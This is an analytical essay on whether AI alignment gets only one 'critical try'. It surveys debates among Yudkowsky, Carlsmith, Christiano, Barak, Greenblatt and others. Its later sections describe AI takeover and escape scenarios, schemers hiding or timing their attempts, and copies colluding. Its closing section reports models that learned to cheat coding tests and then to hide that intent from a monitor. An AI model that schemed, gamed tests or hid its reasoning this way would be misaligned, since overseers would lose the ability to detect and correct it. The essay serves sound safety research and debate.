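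He chose a failure, though, and his first example, Viking 1, could have supported the other side. It was the first American craft to attempt a landing on Mars, and it landed safely. Novelty caused Mars Observer to fail but did not stop Viking from succeeding, so the two cases together suggest that careful people succeed on some first tries and fail on others.

The Maginot Line is an example of learning the wrong lesson from the last war. From 1929 France built a chain of forts along much of its border to prevent a sudden German victory, but left the forested Ardennes lightly defended. French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell within weeks. The French had studied the First World War carefully, but some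 of the conclusions they confidently drew from it were false, and when the invasion exposed the mistake it was too late to extend the forts.

### Many small tries inside one large one

Yudkowsky also imagines French officials in 1929 rejecting the warning that they have only one try. They argue that France will get thousands of tries, because there will be thousands of clashes between French and German soldiers and one soldier's death won't make France fall.

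Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have the same properties as its parts. A war may not be survivable even if each clash in it is. Similarly, the shoe company can redesign a shoe but can't restart itself. In his view, AI development has the same structure. Companies have released many models and fixed many faults in them, and they will fix more, but these are small tries within one large try, the passage from Before to After. Surviving all the small tries so far doesn't give anyone a second chance at the large one.

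The officials also say that an invasion is gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another, so France will learn as it goes. Yudkowsky replies that there won't be time to rebuild the forts between the first battalion's arrival and the second's. Mars Observer's journey was gradual too. Whether a gradual warning helps depends on how long people take to respond, as it did with the ozone layer. One commenter accepted this and drew a more hopeful conclusion for AI, which the analogy doesn't rule out. Forts take years to build, but governments might be able to ban the training of new systems while a crisis was still developing.

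The charge of fallacy is fair against anyone who argues that the whole is survivable because its parts are, but not against anyone who claims only that practice on the parts improves the odds for the whole. An engineer who can build a bridge only once still makes it much more likely to stand by testing every cable.

### Common misreadings

*AGI Ruin* supports Yudkowsky's complaint that critics misread him about learning from weak AI. It says developers can gather "all sorts of information" from less powerful systems, but he doubts they will learn enough. One participant in the 2026 discussion compared his critics to someone who hears a painter ask whether the month's sales will cover the rent and replies that the painter is underrating the importance of sales.

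Yudkowsky's critics had some excuse, since much of *AGI Ruin* argues that experiments on weak systems will mislead people. Sam Marks, whose earlier remarks were among those disputed, restated his view in a comment on the 2026 post. He agrees that there will be critical tries, but thinks that work with weaker AI, including using it to do safety research, could substantially change the chance of catastrophe at each one. He also thinks Yudkowsky rarely engages with the best reasons for believing this. Analogies with spacecraft can't settle how much such work would change the risk.

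The argument doesn't require a sudden takeover either. France would have been just as defeated if the invasion had taken three times as long, provided the French still couldn't respond in time. A faster takeover would make the problem worse, but a slow one could also be irreversible.

Many readers also believe that Yudkowsky wants a mathematical proof of safety before anyone builds a powerful AI, partly because MIRI used to publish mathematical papers. He denies ever wanting this and says mathematics can't provide such a proof. Statistical guarantees hold only under the conditions in which people tested the system, and those conditions change. One commenter thought he was too dismissive of proofs. Cryptographers prove that their protocols are secure under assumptions that they then have to check in the real world, and an AI developer might be able to do the same for a critical core of the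 code.

Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks, in which each artificial neuron applies a fixed mathematical function to its input. For decades most researchers used a complicated S-shaped function that worked badly in networks with many layers. After many failed networks, they found that a far simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, works much better. Yudkowsky fears that the first superintelligence will be built on the alignment equivalent of the S-shaped function.

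### Does a single try have to be a hard one?

France had only one try at the war of 1940, but so did Germany, and Germany's plan worked. A commenter on the post who made this observation concluded that having one try can't by itself make success unlikely. In a war between equals each side has an even chance. The difficulty has to come from somewhere else, and he named two sources, the gap between safe tests and the real event, and how hard the task is to begin with. Space travel is hard in a way that winning a war is not, because in a war you only need to make fewer mistakes than the enemy. (He thinks that AI alignment is hard, and largely agrees with Yudkowsky.)

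A single contest can give the weaker side a better chance than a series. A player with a 70% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-five match 84% of the time, so the weaker player is better off with a single game. If a superintelligence would be the stronger player, humanity would seem to benefit from a single contest, provided the AI also had only one attempt. The AI might have more. If a takeover attempt failed and nobody noticed, or people noticed and drew no lesson from it, the same system or a later one could try again, and humanity would have to win every time.

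Another commenter asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also be doing something difficult for the first time. One answer was that an adult who has to beat a baby at chess doesn't worry about having only one game. The commenter replied that human society, unlike chess, isn't fully predictable, and that the first AI to make an attempt is unlikely to be far enough ahead of people to foresee everything they would do. This reply is persuasive for AI that has only just become dangerous, but much less so for a mature superintelligence.

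The Maginot Line is the weakest of the three cases as history. A commenter who drew on the military historian Bret Devereaux argued that French planners intended the forts only to push the German army into Belgium. They wanted to fight one decisive battle there and avoid repeating the long slaughter of the First World War. The forts worked as planned, but the French field army lost the battle. On this account, the French had not simply prepared for the previous war. Someone replied that war games had shown the danger in the Ardennes, and that dismissing it, as the high command did, was still enough to lose the war.

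The correction weakens the case as an example of misapplied experience, but the French government of 1940 still had no second try. The country did recover, regaining its independence in 1944, because it had allies who were still fighting. Humanity would have no such allies if it lost to a superintelligence.

Kokotajlo thinks "first" and "critical" are both matters of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit is much more of a first try than a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely, even if the capsule carries new astronauts. He also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and any of these handovers could go wrong. If there were two such tries, each with an independent one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%.

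If the only problems were a single critical try and people's usual overconfidence, Kokotajlo would put the chance of failure at about one in three. He puts it at 80 or 90% if companies carry on with their current plans. The increase comes from repeated critical tries, poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy and above all the race between developers. These are one person's rough guesses, but he accepts the argument, and most of his worry is still about the circumstances in which people will make the attempt.

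He adds that tests the AI can't distinguish from the real thing would make a critical try less of a first one. Monitoring, several layers of safeguards, and tools for seeing what an AI is thinking would make it less critical, since developers could catch a failure before it became fatal. A sceptical reply was that a company that caught its AI misbehaving would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up.

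### What first-try success has required

The Apollo 11 crew landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after the kind of trials that Carlsmith describes. Apollo 8 had carried astronauts around the Moon seven months earlier, and Apollo 10 had taken a lander to within about fifteen kilometres of the surface. In a rehearsal shortly before launch, controllers wrongly called off a simulated landing because of a computer alarm, then worked out which alarms they could safely ignore. When similar alarms sounded during the real descent, they let the landing continue. NASA had also learned from failures, including a fire during a ground test in 1967 that killed three astronauts.

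The Moon landing was a critical try for the two men on board, but NASA could have tried again after a failure. Engineers already knew from long-established physics how gravity would act on the lander, so most of what they still had to learn was about their own machines. An AI developer can rehearse as NASA did, but has no equally reliable theory of how a more capable system will behave.

The history of steam power shows what can go wrong when rehearsals don't resemble the final task. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and other inventors improved on it. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he could draw on seventy years of experience, but all of it came from stationary machines. He is said to have left out the brakes and driven into a wall. Pumps didn't need brakes, so even a perfect record with them would not have revealed the problem. Later builders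 could learn from his crash instead of repeating it.

The Wright brothers are sometimes cited as having solved steering before they added power. A commenter on *AI as a science* says instead that they spent years building better gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamic data was wrong, and collected their own, and that they could work out how to steer only once their gliders flew well enough. If alignment is similar, researchers will need fairly capable systems to learn on. That strengthens the case for gradual development, but only as long as people can try again after a failure, as they could after a glider crash.

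Reusing proven parts also helps. A former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's post wrote that about half of the early cubesats, tiny satellites that universities often built from off-the-shelf components, never made contact or stopped transmitting within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, which he attributed partly to experienced companies launching many copies of the same design and partly to universities buying components that had already flown. Even a university's first satellite then consisted mostly of parts that had been tested in space.

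Yudkowsky explains first-try success by saying that good engineers turn down projects they don't know how to do. A nuclear engineer would refuse to build a reactor that had only plain water to absorb neutrons. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that stops people ageing would explain that NASA's methods can't help, because they start from a design that ought to work and nobody has one for the virus. *AI as a science* points out that Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, and draws the related lesson that anyone who has to rely on an untested theory should pick the least ambitious task that will do. Yudkowsky doubts that even the least ambitious task is safe for AI, because the system would have to be powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Usually nobody builds a spacecraft that an aerospace engineer has turned down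 as impossible, but an AI company that turns down a superintelligence may leave the job to a less careful rival.

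## Which situations would leave no second try

Anyone who acts on an assumption that would be fatal if false is making a critical try, whether or not they notice. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith counts even sipping bottled water as one. He also counts a small science experiment near a supervolcano, because the experiment might conceivably set off an eruption that kills everyone. Critical tries are common, so the important question is how likely each one is to fail.

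Success on a critical try doesn't always require skill. Suppose the evidence about the volcano were unclear, and the experimenters put the chance of an eruption at 10%. The volcano might be safe however they ran the experiment. Similarly, AI developers worry about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned so that it can gain power later. If training doesn't normally produce schemers, developers could succeed without ever learning how to prevent scheming. They would still have taken a frightening risk, because they couldn't have known beforehand that schemers were unlikely.

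### Four ways AI could be able to take over

The assumption that concerns Carlsmith most is that AI able to take over will choose not to. He calls this ability a **decisive strategic advantage**, which means the ability to take control of the world against all opposition. One system might have it alone, or several might have it only between them, and he distinguishes four cases:

| Who could take over | What would have to go wrong | Can people avoid the situation? | Time to correct a failure |
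|---|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single system | None, since the attempt would succeed |
| Several AIs, by coordinating | All of them try, and they work together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others | None once they act together |
| Several AIs without coordinating, over a short period | All of them seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because cutting off communication isn't enough | Little, because the attempts come close together |
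| Several AIs without coordinating, over a long period | All of them seek power, perhaps months apart | Easier than over a short period | More, because people can deal with each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as a single agent, however many there are, if they share an origin and are working towards the same result. He thinks people should try to ensure that no such agent could take over, by keeping power widely distributed and continually improving defences. This would be difficult if one system could copy or improve itself much faster than everyone else could respond.

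Those defences may depend on AI. People might need one AI to protect their computers from another, or to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow. Using other AIs to guard against one AI could therefore create a group able to take over together. Carlsmith expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to do this if development continues unabated. He suggests delaying it by giving some of the defensive work to tools that don't pursue goals, and by denying AI systems any private way to communicate. But he thinks it would be difficult to stop highly superintelligent systems from coordinating, especially where people can't understand what the systems are doing.

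A commenter on the essay thought it was hopeless to reason like this about systems that nobody has built. Someone in the 1950s might have feared that an AI in every phone would take over the world, the commenter wrote, yet nobody worries that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, will send everyone the wrong way to the grocery store all at once. Another commenter replied that Siri can't coordinate like that, but agreed that by the time AI can, people may understand it well enough not to worry.

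AI systems could also take power from people without cooperating with each other. One might escape from its developer and copy itself across servers in one country, and another might later do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. They might even be fighting each other. If such escapes happened often enough and people couldn't contain them, people would still lose control.

The danger depends on how close together the escapes are. Suppose two systems each escape at a random time in the same year, and people can contain one escape but not two at once. If they need a week to contain an escape, there is about a 4% chance that the second happens before they contain the first. If they need six months, the chance is 75%.

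The calculation assumes that the escapes are independent. But a war or natural disaster could give many systems an opening at once. The first system to act might also prompt others to act, either because they want a share of what it gains or because people would tighten controls after catching it. Carlsmith quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected an unrecoverable catastrophe to begin during a period of weakness, such as a war or disaster, because recovery would first become impossible then.

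Each new AI system may have a better chance of taking over than the last, so there may be no particular day on which AI becomes able to do so. Developers might therefore not know when they were making a critical try.

### Does gradual progress remove the critical try?

Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that humanity would get "more than one shot at the goal" if AI progress is continuous, with each system only slightly more capable than the last. She thinks the book's claim that there is only one shot requires current AI to be so unlike superintelligence that studying one teaches people nothing about the other. In her view, only a sudden jump in ability would make that plausible, and the book barely argues for one. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein,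 but it has spent plenty of time there. He told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* with the example of an asteroid that astronomers detect so late that there is time for only one real attempt to deflect it. Engineers would bring a lot of relevant experience to the attempt, but they could not try again if it failed. Harms sees some truth in the hope that developers will improve by practising on weaker AI, as a video game player does by fighting weak enemies before the final boss. But he points out that this would be practice on an easier problem.

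They also disagreed about a story in the book, in which engineers leave an AI called Sable to think overnight and it works out how to escape. Harms says the authors deliberately left out an intelligence explosion until after Sable controls the planet. Collier objected in the comments on his reply that Sable still gains radically new abilities in one night. Another commenter answered that the story needs only three technical advances, roughly as many as separated GPT-4 from GPT-5. Whether that counts as a sudden jump depends mostly on how large a step people would call gradual.

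Collier conceded in the same discussion that she had been wrong to say the book depends on an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. She maintained that the book needs some radical discontinuity to show that disaster is certain. She would have accepted the claim that there is "an unacceptably high chance we might all die". Someone, apparently Harms, agreed in a reply that the book doesn't establish certainty.

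She also argued that no level of intelligence is enough to take over the world in every circumstance, because success also depends on practical obstacles and on how people respond with the help of their own AI systems. For example, takeover stories often involve advanced bioengineering, but the biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that an AI could do it without many slow laboratory experiments.

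Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't provide a second attempt at the same test. Collier's argument about circumstances is a better objection, because it gives a reason to doubt that any single AI will ever be able to take over. If defences improve as fast as AI does, people could contain each failure and try again, and gradual progress makes this easier. Gradual progress gives less protection against several AIs acting together, since the defences would themselves be largely AI.

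Some critics object to the word "first". Developers have already built fairly general AI systems that are too weak to disempower humanity, and they will probably build many more before one can. The system that ended human control would be the last of a long series of tries. AI would probably have done much of the research behind it, so it might be unclear whether the try was humanity's. Calling it the "last try" usefully reminds people that they will have had practice, but the name fits only if the try fails. If the system were safe, people would probably build stronger ones, and it would have been the first of several critical tries.

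A commenter on Harms's essay denied that there will be any particular AI system that developers must get right. The commenter compared AI to genetically engineered humans. If these people slowly became smarter and healthier than everyone else, they would come to hold more of the world's wealth and high offices, but there would be no day on which someone built "the superhuman". The commenter thought developers could likewise release imperfect AI, see what went wrong and fix the next version.

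Another commenter replied that the point of no return could come long before AI visibly held power, and that nothing would signal its arrival. Turning back had already become more expensive, though no AI had seized power. Five years earlier, little of the stock market's value had depended on AI. By the time of the discussion, one participant estimated that AI accounted for over 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and expected a ban on further development to cause a crash.

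### When there is no decisive moment

The philosopher Toby Ord has described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than several events that are bad in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual AI version of this "decisive" risk. She contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

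Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals routinely break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

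A healthier society might have survived the cyberattack, even though the attack looks like the decisive moment. The same event could be recoverable in one decade but not in the next, depending on how much damage people had left unrepaired. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries while society as a whole becomes more fragile.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that societies are now far more interconnected, as people saw when COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This makes a global collapse more plausible but doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic.

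Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to unrecoverable failure that needs no triggering event. Even the slowest of Carlsmith's four situations requires AI systems that seek power in ways people don't want, but here every AI could be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, institutions could manage without people and would have less reason to look after them. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

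One chain of events in their account has four steps, each of which people could reverse if they acted at the time:

| Step | How people could reverse it | What makes this harder later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace workers with AI | Strike, or pass laws that protect jobs | Strikes lose their force once AI does the work, and fewer people learn the skills |
| The state taxes AI profits and pays people an income | Vote for a different system | People depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes |
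| The state automates its army, police and offices | Elect a government that hires people again | Few soldiers or officials remain who could refuse an order |
| The state stops responding to voters | Protest or revolt | AI predicts unrest and helps the state suppress it |

By the fourth step, people would want to strike, withhold taxes or win over the army, but the earlier steps would have taken away most of the force of these methods. Suppose, for illustration, that people start with 100 units of political power, each step removes a fifth of what they have left, and reversing a step takes 50 units. They have 80 units after the first step, 64 after the second and 51 after the third, so they could still reverse a step. After the fourth they have 41 and no longer can. The fourth step removes less power than any earlier one, so someone watching for a large loss would miss it.

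This chain still contains a moment when recovery becomes impossible. But as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay remarked, any fatal disaster must, so pointing this out adds no information. If the fatal step looked just like the steps before it, people couldn't prepare specially for it.

People might also fail to reverse their loss of influence while they still could. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and governments would worry about falling behind their rivals. The economy might be growing quickly, with many people richer than before, which would make the loss easy to overlook. Some remedies would make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed that a process should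 count as a critical try if people are unlikely to stop it, whether they are unable or unwilling to.

### What this does to the two-way division

The division between recoverable and unrecoverable failures still works for final outcomes, because people either can regain control or they can't. It works less well for judging failures one at a time. A regulator could correctly judge each of the four steps reversible, approve it, and still end up with a loss that nobody could reverse. The French officials in Yudkowsky's story made a similar mistake when they thought a war was survivable because each clash was. To avoid it, a regulator would have to ask whether people could reverse each step and what else they could still reverse after it.

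Leaving a repairable failure unrepaired can also make the next failure harder to survive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

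Critics doubt that people would let the chain of events run to its end. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as people resisting disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and striking Hollywood writers demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier protesters were. He also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

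Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to argue that AI would help states suppress it. That argument is reasonable for the late stages, when policing no longer requires people, but much weaker for the early ones, when companies still need workers and strikes still hurt them. The machine-breakers show that people resist, but Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

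His stronger argument may be that countries differ. A country that kept people in charge could show others what they had lost, and might be able to help them, as France's allies did in 1944. But it would have to keep up with its rivals in the meantime, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put countries that rely on people at a disadvantage.

Jedlička doesn't predict a safe outcome either. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious upheaval before the technology arrives, perhaps between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost their jobs to it. That conflict might stop the gradual loss of control, but it might also be the kind of crisis in which several AI systems try to take power at once.

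## What survivable failures teach about unsurvivable ones

In an argument with Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, agreed that conditions in which a mistake can kill everyone differ from conditions in which it can't. But he thought they might still be alike in the ways that matter to an alignment method. He compared this to building a machine in America and using it in Australia, which usually works because the two places are alike in the ways that matter to most machines.

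**Transfer** is the extent to which a lesson or safeguard found under safe conditions still holds under dangerous ones. Practising on hundreds of survivable failures would help prepare developers for a critical try if transfer is good, but would teach them to fix the wrong things if it is poor.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity irreversibly, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but denied that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. He pointed out that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study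 and unmet goals for understanding AI systems.

He also denied that alignment methods would have to work across one drastic jump from weak AI to strong. Developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable, so each round of training has to cover only a small change. Training also rewards impressive performance, so it works against any system that hides its abilities while it waits for a better moment. He argued that people will have seen AI do only slightly less impressive things before it can design dangerous nanotechnology.

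Yudkowsky warned that an AI that deceives its developers would hide other problems from them. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on those too, and if they don't, they die and the other problems never matter. This is a good answer as long as deception stays solved, but a method that stops one system from deceiving people might not stop a more capable one.

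Christiano was less hopeful about institutions. He thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure wouldn't force them to solve it in time. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He pointed out that nobody can sell an AI system for running a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. That gives companies a reason to fix the faults customers notice, though not necessarily the ones that would appear only if the system could take over. Marks also thought AI might try to deceive people before it was good at it, giving researchers some chances to improve their methods.

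Lessons from survivable failures can apply well to slightly different conditions but poorly to very different ones. Christiano illustrated this with animal breeding. He thought humans bred for friendliness would quite likely stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If careful and friendly breeders continued the process, he thought it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

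When the dispute resumed in 2026, one participant said the question had always been whether researchers learn *enough* from weak systems. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, replied that this makes the dispute quantitative, and that *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* contains no argument that could determine the quantities.

Marks agreed, and said the answer depends partly on how long people have with weaker AI, how well they use that time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He calls preparation important if ignoring it would make a forecast of catastrophe substantially worse. Neither Marks, Greenblatt, nor Yudkowsky's post gives a figure for how much transfer to expect.

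A simple calculation shows why estimates could differ so much. The participant who had stressed "enough" described Yudkowsky's view as being that a single relevant difference between the safe and dangerous cases would probably be fatal. Suppose there are several such differences, that they are independent, and that any one of them could defeat an alignment method. The table gives the chance that the method still works:

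| Chance that each difference defeats the method | 3 differences | 10 differences | 30 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |

Two people could agree on a list of ten differences and still disagree about whether the method has a 90% or an 11% chance of working. To settle it, they would need to know how often such differences make alignment methods fail.

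### Barak's chain of models

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, restarted the argument in 2025 with some quick responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks the book draws sharp lines where the world changes gradually. He imagines a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and doing more work in the world. Researchers would only have to apply what they had learned from all the models so far to the next one, rather than apply lessons from harmless chatbots directly to a system that could take over.

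If AI systems develop a tendency to pursue their own goals covertly, Barak expects it to change gradually from one model to the next. Whether it grows or shrinks, he expects people to see it long before it could kill everyone. An early system might leak private data, and later ones might do progressively greater harm. He doesn't claim that this guarantees safety, because people might explain each failure away. In that case, he says, humanity would have missed all of its many chances to fix the problem.

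Yudkowsky replied that moving gradually from Before to After doesn't remove the difference between them, because in After "failure kills the observer". Whatever people learned in Before still has to hold in After, even if they never noticed the transition.

MIRI's online supplement to the book also uses the example of Bob, the mock dictator of his town, who has no real opportunity to abuse his power. Developers might hope to test an AI better by reading its mind, or by tricking it into believing that it could take over. But they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether a tricked AI was in the same state of mind as one with a real opportunity. They couldn't fully test that theory without giving an AI that opportunity. The AI's mind would also change as it became more capable, and it might build successors that thought differently.

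Barak extended the story, arguing that in reality there would be a series of Bobs, beginning with an intern, then a junior worker and a manager of other Bobs. Later Bobs might become the real mayor of a town or run a province. Every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful until one ruled the world, even though none was yet perfect at anything else. Barak thinks this is possible but very unlikely.

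This is a better test than the mock dictatorship, because a real mayor can take real bribes. If the Bobs want money or comfort, some will take bribes and get caught. But a Bob who wants to rule the country, and expects a promotion if he behaves, has good reason to be an excellent mayor. The series would therefore expose a misaligned AI early if it had many small, immediate wants, but might not if it had a single distant ambition.

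Another commenter showed how a steady change in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and that it will try once the estimate reaches 23%. It would look harmless for 22 days and try on day 23. If its developers tricked it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. The developers would probably stop it and could then study the attempt. The commenter didn't know what they could do next to keep it from trying when its chances were better.

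Barak objected that this treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. Companies will run many copies of many models, and if each copy makes its own judgement, some will act too early and reveal the problem. If a thousand copies each had an independent 0.5% chance of acting early, the chance that at least one did would be 99%. But copies of one model might all reason the same way and decide to wait, so watching a thousand would reveal little more than watching one.

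Kraus found no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp divide between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too dangerous. He guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares expect machine intelligence to jump, as human intelligence jumped past that of chimpanzees. The 23% example doesn't depend on such a jump, but it does require an AI that plans ahead, judges its chances fairly well and is willing to wait.

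A related exchange concerned the book's story about Sable, an AI that works out overnight how to escape. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after sixteen more hours of computing. One reply was that training methods often give good results when developers apply them lightly and bad ones when they push harder, because the AI learns to satisfy the measure of success rather than do what people wanted. Barak accepts that results can get worse with scale, but expects that people could see it happening.

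He also argued that if superintelligence needs a completely new approach, so that today's lessons won't apply, then it is probably further away and current development is less dangerous. Someone replied that it might come from combining today's methods with a new idea, which could arrive at any time. Barak called this anti-empirical, because people could explain away any evidence by supposing an unknown breakthrough that makes every present alignment method useless. He has a point, but researchers sometimes find new methods, so the possibility deserves some weight.

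### When the AI systems are willing to wait

Greenblatt asked Barak to suppose that scheming AI systems were perfectly allied, so that each valued a later system's takeover as much as its own. An early schemer would then have no reason to attempt a takeover with poor odds. Barak thought it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with future models and wait for one of them to act.

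Greenblatt then described a harder case, in which AI becomes able to hide its scheming reliably at one level of ability and able to take over only at a higher level. Researchers could study schemers only below the first level, but their methods would have to keep working up to the second. Just below the first level, they would catch some schemers and miss many. If they tried a new method and caught none, they wouldn't know whether it had stopped the scheming or had made the AI slightly better at hiding it.

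He suggested that researchers might get around this by deliberately creating schemers with conflicting goals. These systems wouldn't expect to benefit from a successor's takeover, so they might take more risks or accept a deal to reveal themselves. Greenblatt called his example relatively pessimistic, and he expects researchers to be able to study real schemers in advance. But he worries that they could easily do it badly, especially if AI was speeding up AI research and they had little time. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study. He added that researchers might learn only that the problems were getting worse and that they had no good solution yet.

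Kokotajlo also expects progress to be continuous, but so fast that the most useful failures may never happen. In these failures, an AI would seize its developer's data centre or win the trust of the developer's executives, and people would then catch it and shut it down. He doesn't expect any, but he would be more hopeful if he expected several before any AI could take over, because developers could learn from them how to control systems of that strength.

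Another commenter thought that current alignment methods make failures "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size". Each new model might be slightly more likely to cause an enormous disaster, without any medium-sized disasters first. If the chance of a fatal failure rose from 0.1% to 1% and then to 5%, all three models would most likely appear to work well, and people could see a good record and miss the rising risk. Barak expects the size of the failures to grow, perhaps exponentially, in which case people will have warnings and will need to act on them.

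### How the feedback breaks

Barak's series of models is useful only if people notice the failures along the way. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes several ways they might miss them. Iterative design means trying something, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if this works for alignment, so people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. Two familiar cases are AI suddenly becoming much more capable and AI deliberately deceiving people, but he thinks the process can also fail in simpler and more reliable ways.

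In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers find they can earn the money by removing the messages. The program keeps failing, but silently, and probably gets worse over time. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, has the same effect, because it rewards both good answers and bad answers whose faults people don't notice. The AI doesn't have to be clever or intend to deceive anyone for this to happen.

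People can also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans with the world. He never thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb, though the AI would have told him. No amount of testing the generator as a power source would have prompted him to ask.

Asking an AI what to worry about would help only someone who could judge the answer. In another of his examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder and has two AI advisers. One says the powder will explode, and the other says the enemy is performing a ceremony that lets him see from afar. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, even after hearing them argue. Choosing a human expert is hard for the same reason, since people who know nothing about a field often can't tell its good practitioners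 from its bad ones.

Sometimes the feedback is accurate but comes too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test could have shown what it would do to a population over several decades. Wentworth suggests that something similar but worse might slowly make people too aggressive or too dull to respond to a later danger.

In other cases, what people can measure quickly isn't what they care about. Wentworth borrows an example from Christiano in which someone wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, and can try different arguments to see which ones work. But trial and error can't show Bob whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, so a system that improves by trial and error will become better at persuading him than at helping him decide.

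Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide their problems all the time and humanity is still here. He replies that humanity survived only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. A commenter objects instead that fields differ by degree in how quick and clear their feedback is. Researchers can often restate a difficult problem so that they can test solutions on a toy version. Lessons therefore transfer better in some areas of alignment than in others, and researchers can work on improving how well they transfer.

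*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers a favourable case in which an AI is fairly powerful, more or less under control, and corrigible in familiar situations. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. The essay examines whether careful developers could improve such a system step by step until it was corrigible everywhere. It still describes trying to build a corrigible superintelligence as reckless and likely to fail.

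### What the experiments have found

OpenAI researchers have observed something very like the software executive's mistake. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao et al., 2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. On some coding tasks, the model wrote that it would cheat the tests and then did so. The researchers penalised it for such reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning its intention.

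Cheating on a coding test is much less serious than taking over the world, and the researchers found the cheating because they had other ways to check the model's work. But the experiment shows that training can remove the evidence of a fault without fixing it. A developer who had read only the model's written reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

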